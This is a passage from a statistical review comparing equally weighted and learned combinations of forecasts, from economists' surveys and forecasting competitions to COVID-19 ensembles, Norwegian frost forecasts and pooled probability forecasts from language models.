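The model also appears to have had newer data than the experts. In the one example of its reasoning that Ren and Wang print, it forecasts the last quarter of 1999 by checking the experts against the actual third-quarter figure, which did not exist until months after the experts had made their one-year-ahead forecasts for the last quarter. When the researchers removed any one of the prompt's three instructions, the gain fell to 3% or 4% and was no longer statistically significant. The instruction to use the recent trend mattered as much as the one to weigh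 the experts by their records, as one would expect if part of the gain came from newer data. A fair comparison would use only quarters after the model's training data ends and only outcomes published before each survey round.

### Forecasting competitions

Competitions remove much of the benefit of hindsight because entrants submit forecasts without seeing the outcomes. The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised since 1982, are the best known.

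The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 time series, many from business and economics. The organisers, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, reported that 12 of the 17 most accurate entries were combinations, mostly of standard statistical methods. Their benchmark was the plain average of three versions of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a running average that gives recent observations more weight. The benchmark beat all six entries that relied purely on machine learning. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, was nearly 10% more accurate than the benchmark.

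The second-placed entry used decision trees to weight a handful of standard methods according to features of each series, such as the strength of its trend. The trees learned from thousands of series, so the weights did not depend on one short record. Estimation error should matter least in this setting, and the learned weights did well. But the entry also combined different methods from those in the benchmark, so its result does not show how much the learning added.

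In the M5 competition of 2020, entrants forecast 42,840 series of Walmart's unit sales up to 28 days ahead. The winner built 220 gradient-boosted tree models, which add many small decision trees together, and averaged six of them with equal weights to forecast each product in each store. The models differed in which part of the data they learned from and in how they produced forecasts for later days. The winner averaged the models after extensive learning, so the result supports both learning and averaging.

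### A trained combination against an average of the same two models

Competition entries usually differ in many ways at once, but Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) varied fewer things in *The Simulacrum*. Montero-Manso had led the team that came second in M4.

They simulated series as mixtures of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, a family of models that forecast a series from its own past values and past errors. Each simulated series was

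$$y_t = w\,y_t^{\text{ETS}}+(1-w)\,y_t^{\text{ARIMA}},$$

where the same random shocks drove both components and $w$ was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to forecast these mixtures directly, without fitting the two models first. The alternative was the equally weighted average of two other networks, one trained only on exponential smoothing and one only on ARIMA. All three networks learned from simulations alone, and Montero-Manso and Scharth then tested them on real series. The table gives the percentage of series on which the trained combination had the lower error.

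| Collection | Yearly series | Quarterly series |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 48.2 | 54.9 |
| M4 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| Tourism | 59.1 | 52.9 |

On the two large M4 sets, the trained combination won on barely more than half of the series. The M1 yearly set has only 181 series, so its 48% win rate is well within chance of one half. These win counts don't measure how large the wins and losses were. A method can win half the time and still have the lower average error if its losses are smaller than its wins.

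Simulation can produce any number of training series, so a shortage of training data cannot explain the near tie. But the simulated series had at most 64 observations and the two model families overlap, so a single series often doesn't contain enough information to determine its own $w$. The best guess is then close to the average $w$ used in training, which is one half. The network has probably learned to use nearly equal weights in those cases, which would be the right response.

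Combining forecasts helped on the yearly M4 series, where the trained combination had a scaled error of 3.01, compared with 3.08 for the ARIMA network and 3.09 for the exponential smoothing network.

### COVID-19 forecasts in real time

Epidemics change faster than economies, so past accuracy is a less reliable guide to future accuracy. From April 2020, the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method of combining them changed.

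Each team submitted quantiles, such as the number of deaths that it thought had a 90% chance of not being exceeded. For each quantile level, the Hub combined the teams' values into one. The score for $K$ quantiles $q_k$ at levels $\tau_k$, when the outcome is $y$, is

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}2\,\bigl(\mathbb 1\{y\le q_k\}-\tau_k\bigr)(q_k-y),$$

which approximates the CRPS. If the 90% quantile is 500 and 400 people die, the term is 20. If 600 die it is 180, because an outcome above that quantile should be rare.

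The Hub first averaged the quantiles, but in July 2020 it switched to their median because software errors or faulty data occasionally led some teams to submit extreme forecasts. In February 2021, for example, Ohio reported a large batch of deaths from earlier weeks, and the forecasts that followed differed by orders of magnitude. If four models forecast 300, 350, 400 and 40,000 deaths, their mean is above 10,000 and their median is 375. Like the mean, the median treats every model alike and needs no training.

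Ray and colleagues also tested trained ensembles, including a weighted median that gives models with better past scores more influence. Some models went from among the best to among the worst within a few weeks, so a weight based on last month's accuracy could favour a model just as it began to fail. Health departments also revised their counts, sometimes substantially, which could change the ranking of the models. The researchers therefore trained their ensembles on the figures available on each date, since corrected counts would have given the ensembles information that nobody had at the time.

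Ray and colleagues fixed the methods to be compared by 3 May 2021 and evaluated them on forecasts up to March 2022, for both American states and European countries. Few survey studies have this protection against choosing methods after the fact. They conclude that the equally weighted median is a good choice when models are unreliable and their rankings shift, and that training can help where some models have a stable record of doing well. In November 2021, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted a trained ensemble for deaths but kept the plain median for cases. Ray and colleagues did not test more complex learned combiners, which would generally need more training data.

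### Climate models and the AI Weather Quest

Climate researchers have tested unequal weights on models from different centres. In 2002 Slava Kharin and Francis Zwiers combined ten atmospheric models' simulations of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the large-scale circulation. In the tropics the simple mean had the smallest error. Outside the tropics, a regression that corrected the mean did best. A regression with a separate weight for each model did worse than both, which Kharin and Zwiers put down to a sample too small to estimate so many weights. The weather experiments showed a similar pattern, in which learning helped when the combiner only had to adjust the mean and hurt when it also had to rank the models.

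In 2013, Timothy DelSole, Xiaosong Yang and Michael Tippett tested whether unequal weights are significantly better than equal ones for seasonal forecasts of temperature and rainfall, and at most places they could not reject equal weights. That fits the other records, but Frazier and colleagues showed that such tests have little power when the two combinations share the same members, so a small gain could have gone undetected.

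Guan and colleagues won ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a real-time forecasting competition, in autumn 2025. They used learned corrections to produce two versions of their forecasts. The final step involved very little learning, since for each variable the team chose one version, the other or their equal average. One season's win is not enough to tell whether fitted weights would have done better.

### First frost in Norway, where equal weights lost

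Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, found a case in which learning a weight helped. They forecast the date of the first hard freeze, a day with a mean temperature below 0 °C, at 103 places in Norway and neighbouring parts of Fennoscandia. On 1 October a forecaster there has a month-old seasonal forecast with about 150 members from five weather centres, and a new ECMWF forecast with 11 members that ends on 15 November.

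The simplest combination is a *linear pool*, which averages the two probabilities that frost has come by day $t$:

$$F(t)=\omega F_{\text{seasonal}}(t)+(1-\omega)F_{\text{fresh}}(t).$$

Equal weights mean $\omega=0.5$. Cunen and colleagues estimated $\omega$ separately for each place from 19 autumns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each year from 1999 to 2018. They also tried methods with three parameters, which can shift and widen the combined distribution as well as weight the sources. The score is equivalent to the CRPS.

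| Forecast | Sources corrected first | Raw sources |
|---|---|---|
| Past frost dates only | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast alone | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Fresh forecast alone | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Equal weights | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| One learned weight | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Three parameters, Gaussian method | 0.0762 | 0.0772 |
| Three parameters, beta method | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

With corrected sources, one learned weight gave 3% less error than equal weights, which did no better than the seasonal forecast alone. Several other methods with one or two parameters also beat equal weights, but the three-parameter methods did worse, as one would expect with 19 cases. With uncorrected sources, the three-parameter methods did best by a wide margin because their extra parameters corrected errors in the centre and spread. Most of that gain comes from correction, so it is weak evidence about weighting.

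The 3% gain is limited evidence. The 103 places share much of their weather, so the test covers 20 autumns rather than 2,060 independent cases. Leaving out one year at a time also trains the method on years after the one it forecasts.

Cunen and colleagues suggest that the forecast combination puzzle was absent because weather forecasts come from physical models, whereas economic forecasts often come from statistical models of past data. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the climate models that Kharin and Zwiers and DelSole's team studied were also physical, and equal weights performed well there.

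Simulations in the same study suggest a simpler reason. Cunen and colleagues generated frost dates and forecasts from ordinary probability distributions, using 1,000 training years and varying only the quality of the sources and the size of the ensembles. With ensembles of 100 and 20 members and two equally informative, unbiased sources, equal weights and a learned weight both scored 0.0702. When one source was less informative, equal weights scored 0.0786 and the learned weight 0.0766. When that source was also biased, the scores were 0.0836 and 0.0776.

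In the real data, the better source depended on location, and that pattern stays the same from year to year. Near the coast, the first hard freeze often comes after 15 November, when the fresh forecast has already ended, so the learned weights there favoured the seasonal forecast. In the far north and inland to the east, frost comes early and the fresh forecast deserves more weight. Because the pattern is stable and two sources need only one weight, the weighting is easier to learn here than for the ECB's panel, which has dozens of forecasters with nearly identical errors, or for the COVID-19 models, whose accuracy rankings could change within a month.

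## Comparisons of pooled forecasts from language models

Surveys of economists provide short forecast records, and their panels keep changing. Language models avoid both problems because a researcher can put the same thousand questions to dozens of models and get a forecast from every model on each one. Some groups of models have forecast several thousand of the same yes-or-no events. With that many cases, errors in estimating each model's weight reduce accuracy only slightly, so learned weights are much more likely to outperform equal weights.

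A test on past events can be unreliable if the model has had access to the outcomes, as may have happened in Ren and Wang's test. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outcomes in a model's training data from later information in its inputs, such as an updated web page.

### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether a combination of two models can match a third model that is better than either. They used forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects questions before anyone knows the outcomes. Not every model had forecast every question, so they formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 models. Each group had 7 to 18 models and 1,006 to 2,969 questions that all its members had forecast. Within each group, they took every pair in which both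 models scored worse than the group's best model, which gave 1,121 pairs in total.

For each pair they fitted two weights on a random half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The learned linear pool is

$$\hat p=\min\bigl(1,\;w_1p_1+w_2p_2\bigr),\qquad w_1,w_2\ge 0,$$

with the weights that give the lowest Brier score on the training half. Another version weights the log-odds of the two forecasts, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, and converts the sum back to a probability. The table gives the share of pairs that reached each standard on the test half.

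| Rule | Matched or beat the group's best model | Within 5% of its score | At least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 6.2% | 30.8% | 65.7% |
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 4.6% | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 41.7% | 91.2% |

The learned linear pool had a lower error than the simple mean for 949 of the 1,121 pairs, or 85%. The theory predicts this for two weights and at least 500 training cases, because estimating the weights should raise the error by only about 0.4%. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, 97 pairs remained. The learned pool matched or beat the best model for 67% of these pairs, and the simple mean did so for 12%.

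Pooling more than two models helped little. The best learned linear pool of two models matched or beat the group's best model in 11 of the 16 groups. The best pool of three did so in 12 groups, and the best pools of four and five did so in 11. Pools of five did no better than pairs despite having far more chances to do well by luck, since the largest group has 136 possible pairs and 6,188 possible sets of five.

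### How much of the gain comes from rescaling

The learned weights need not add up to one, so the pooled forecast can be lower or higher than every model's forecast, which an average cannot be. In one group, the weights were 0.45 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 on Mistral Large. This pool gives 61% when both models forecast 90%, and 34% when both forecast 50%. The pool's Brier score was 0.152, against 0.180 for the group's best model, Claude 3 Opus.

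Lowering every forecast helps if the models overestimate how often the answer is yes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions were 7 to 14 percentage points too high on average. The log-odds pool cannot correct this bias well because the log-odds of 50% are zero, so two forecasts of 50% produce a pooled forecast of 50% whatever the weights. That may be why learned weights in log-odds form rarely matched the best model.

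In one group of finance questions, the fitted weights for the pair of models were 0.54 and 0, so the combined forecast was one model's forecast multiplied by 0.54. It scored 0.201, against 0.247 for the group's best model.

The weights in the 16 main groups also suggest that rescaling matters a lot. In nine groups, the weights of the best pair sum to between 0.66 and 0.80. In the other seven, which mostly contain newer models, they sum to between 0.99 and 1.06, so the pool is close to an ordinary weighted average. The learned pool matched or beat the best model in eight of the nine groups with low sums and in three of the other seven.

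As a control, Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately with *Platt scaling*, which multiplies the log-odds of a forecast by one fitted number and adds another. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best model in 7 of 16 groups, while the best pair did so in 11. The recalibrated model matched or beat the best pair in only two groups, so rescaling one model does not reproduce the whole gain from pairing.

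However, this control favours the pairs, because Peng and colleagues used scores on the test questions to pick the best of 1,121 pairs but the best of only 190 recalibrated models. A closer control would multiply the simple mean of each pair by one fitted factor. Any further gain from fitting a second weight would then come from weighting the two models differently. Without that comparison, the increase from 6.2% to 28.1% is good evidence that learning from past cases helps, but weak evidence that unequal weights help.

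### The choice of test questions

Some ForecastBench questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only one. Peng and colleagues split the parts at random, so parts of one question can be in both the training half and the test half. Two weights are too few to store hundreds of answers, so this probably inflates the scores very little. But parts that depend on the same event are not independent, so the test half has fewer independent cases than its size suggests.

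Peng and colleagues analyzed each subject separately, keeping all parts of a question together. The learned linear pool matched or beat the best model for 22% of pairs on politics and 82% on finance. The paper does not report the simple mean's results for these splits. The finance result is less impressive than it sounds, because the best single models there scored between 0.210 and 0.247, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

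They also picked each group's best model by its score on the test questions. Some of that score is luck, so the standard is slightly too hard for every pool. Counting the groups in which at least one pair succeeds favors pooling, because one lucky pair is enough. Neither choice biases the comparison between learned and equal weights over all pairs, since both are tested on the same pairs against the same best model. But the pairs overlap heavily, with GPT-4.1 alone in 11 of the 16 groups, so the 1,121 pairs provide much less evidence than 1,121 independent trials would.

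A random split also mixes dates, so some training questions resolved after some test questions, and the test does not measure how well the weights keep working over time.

### Fifteen models and 94 clean questions

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) gave 15 models 254 statements based on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, and asked for the probability that each was true. The models could not search the internet. The latest training cutoff among them was August 2025, so he tested on the 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025 and trained his methods for combining the forecasts on the other 160.

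On the test questions, a logistic regression that took all 15 forecasts as inputs had a Brier score of 0.241, and a small neural network scored 0.264. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The regression and the neural network also beat every individual model.

Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than everything except the logistic regression. The regression improved on the mean by 0.072, and a constant 50% would have improved on it by 0.063. Much of what the combiners learned may therefore have been that these models, without access to news, deserved little confidence.

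Douven also measured how often each method gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one, which doesn't reward moving every forecast towards 50%. The mean did so 49.8% of the time, no better than chance, while the regression did so 63% of the time and the network 66%. With 94 questions, the standard error of each figure is about 6 points, so the regression and the network probably learned more than to move forecasts towards 50%, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The network's forecast was closer to the outcome than the mean on 62 of the 94 questions. The regression's was closer on only 46, so its lower average error came from much smaller errors on a minority of questions.

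Douven attributes the gains to disagreement among the models. Nine of the regression's 15 weights were negative, so the pooled probability fell when those models' forecasts rose and the other forecasts stayed the same. The size of a model's weight had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how unrelated its errors were to the other models' errors, and of −0.08 with its accuracy. With 15 models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.48 arises by chance about 7% of the time. The weights are also imprecise. For least squares, estimating 15 weights from 160 cases would add about 10% to the error. Highly correlated members often get negative weights anyway.

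He then searched for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one was

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(p_{\text{Gemini Pro}}-p_{\text{Claude Haiku}})}} ,$$

which depends only on the gap between two models. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as well as the regression with all 15 models. The formula gives 50% when the two models agree and never leaves the range from 27% to 73%, so caution must explain much of its score. The test is not fully independent either, because the network that Douven imitated had trained on 48 of the 94 clean questions. The formula is a hint that disagreement carries information, but a larger set of new questions would have to confirm it.

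Leaked outcomes affected the results on older questions. All 11 models with some questions that resolved before their training cutoff were more accurate on those questions, by 5 to 26 percentage points. Across the original 208 questions, the average of the five small models that Douven ran locally had a 36% higher Brier score than the average of the ten large commercial ones. On the questions without leaked outcomes, the gap was 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth instead of second.

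The combiners learned from these contaminated questions, where a model could get a large weight by having memorized the answers. Douven thinks this put the combiners at a disadvantage, since their weights were then applied to questions whose answers no model could have memorized. That seems right, and it makes their lead over the mean somewhat more convincing. Training on clean questions might well produce different weights.

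### A supervisor that reads ten forecasts

Ren and Wang asked a language model to combine the forecasts of the ECB's panel. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete forecasting system at the investment firm Bridgewater that includes a similar step. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 each search the news independently and forecast a probability. A supervising model then reads all ten forecasts with their reasoning, identifies disagreements and runs new searches to resolve them. The system replaces the simple mean with the supervisor's forecast only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

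The scores below are for 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten, no new search | 0.1168 |
| Supervisor reads all ten, searches, replaces the mean only when confident | 0.1125 |
| Simple mean, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

The supervisor that read every forecast but made no new searches did 2.5% worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues found from its reasoning that it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The supervisor that searched did 1.3% better than the mean, but it had both new information and a rule that kept the mean in doubtful cases, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Comparing it with an eleventh copy that searched without seeing the other ten forecasts would show whether reading them adds anything.

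The supervisor's 1.3% lead over the simple mean is doubtful because Alur and colleagues report the supervisors and the mean in separate comparisons, each with a single forecast as a baseline. That baseline scored 0.1199 in the supervisors' comparison and 0.1182 in the other, a difference of 0.0017, which is larger than the supervisor's lead of 0.0015.

Search has a much clearer effect on the individual forecasts. In another experiment on ForecastBench, the system's Brier score was 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with the best search method. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained leaked information from after the forecast date. When they removed every result that their automatic checker flagged, the Brier score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

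The largest gain came from correcting the mean. Alur and colleagues multiplied its log-odds by $\sqrt3$, a value from earlier theoretical work, so they did not have to fit any parameters. This moves a forecast of 70% to 81% and one of 30% to 19%. The correction lowered the error by 5.6%, to 0.1076. The complete system, including the supervisor, has the same reported error, so these figures show no gain from the supervisor once the forecasts have been corrected.

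The direction of the correction depends on the forecasts. Alur and colleagues' models could search and were too cautious, so moving their forecasts away from 50% helped. Douven's models could not search and were too confident, so moving their forecasts towards 50% helped. For many of the older models in Peng and colleagues' groups, the useful correction was towards zero. All three corrections can work on an average without the separate members.

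### Mean or median

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub chose the median over the mean to guard against extreme forecasts. Alur and colleagues compared the median with the mean on the same 498 questions for two human crowds, a survey of the general public and a panel of *superforecasters* (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). The same comparison is possible for language models with Alur and colleagues' ten runs and Douven's 15 models.

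| Crowd | Forecasts per question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | about 49 | 0.1586 | 0.1450 |
| Superforecasters | about 8 | 0.1123 | 0.1110 |
| Ten runs of one model, with search | 10 | 0.1140 | 0.1138 |
| Fifteen different models, no search | 15 | 0.313 | 0.343 |

The median was 9% better for the public, 1% better for the superforecasters and no different for the repeated runs of one model. This is probably because members of the public sometimes give extreme answers, as some of the Hub's teams did. Superforecasters make fewer such mistakes, and ten runs of one model rarely differ much.

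For Douven's models, the median was 10% worse than the mean. This can happen when members are confident and often wrong. If eight models forecast 80% and seven forecast 20%, the median is 80% and the mean is 52%. If the majority is right only half the time, the median's average Brier score is 0.34 and the mean's is 0.25. The median protects against a few bad members, but when most are unreliable, the mean does better because it tends to stay closer to 50%.

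### Models that make the same mistakes

Averaging ten runs of o3 lowers the squared error by only 3.6%, from 0.1182 to 0.1140. By the formula for correlated errors, the runs' errors must correlate at about 0.96, which makes the ten runs equivalent to about 1.04 independent forecasts. Spiro's figures suggest that averaging different models helps slightly more. Over his 568 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet correlated at 0.82, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors correlated at about 0.75 with those of each of the other two. At the average correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Averaging the three lowers the squared error by about 15%, and averaging any number of models with the same correlation could not lower it by more than 23%.

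Leaked answers do not explain the correlation. When Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with near certainty, the average correlation rose slightly to 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the shared outcome makes errors correlate, as it does in a reliable weather ensemble. If two forecasters gave unrelated random probabilities, centred on 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time, their errors would correlate at 0.86. We therefore can't tell from a correlation of 0.77 whether the models reason alike. His comparison with human forecasters, whose errors he puts at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, needs the same caution unless those figures come from similar questions.

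Aitchison and colleagues avoid this difficulty by comparing the models' forecasts with one another instead of their errors. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and limited each team to five forecasts per question, with at most three from any one of five models. They scored all 101 possible teams, averaging each team's five forecasts with equal weights.

The best ensemble had two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It included none from Kimi K2.5. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, even with the best replacement. Leaving out the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6, and leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own,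 but its forecasts differed more from those of the other commercial models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could replace each other.

The result fits the theory, but the sample is small. Suppose Grok 4's forecast for an event is 90%, four other forecasts are 10%, and the event happens. Including Grok 4 raises the team's average forecast from 10% to 26%, which adds 1.2 points to its average score over 113 questions. Two such questions would account for all of Grok 4's apparent value. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals. They regard the ranking of the models' contributions as reliable and the sizes as only indicative, but the ranking also needs a test on new questions.
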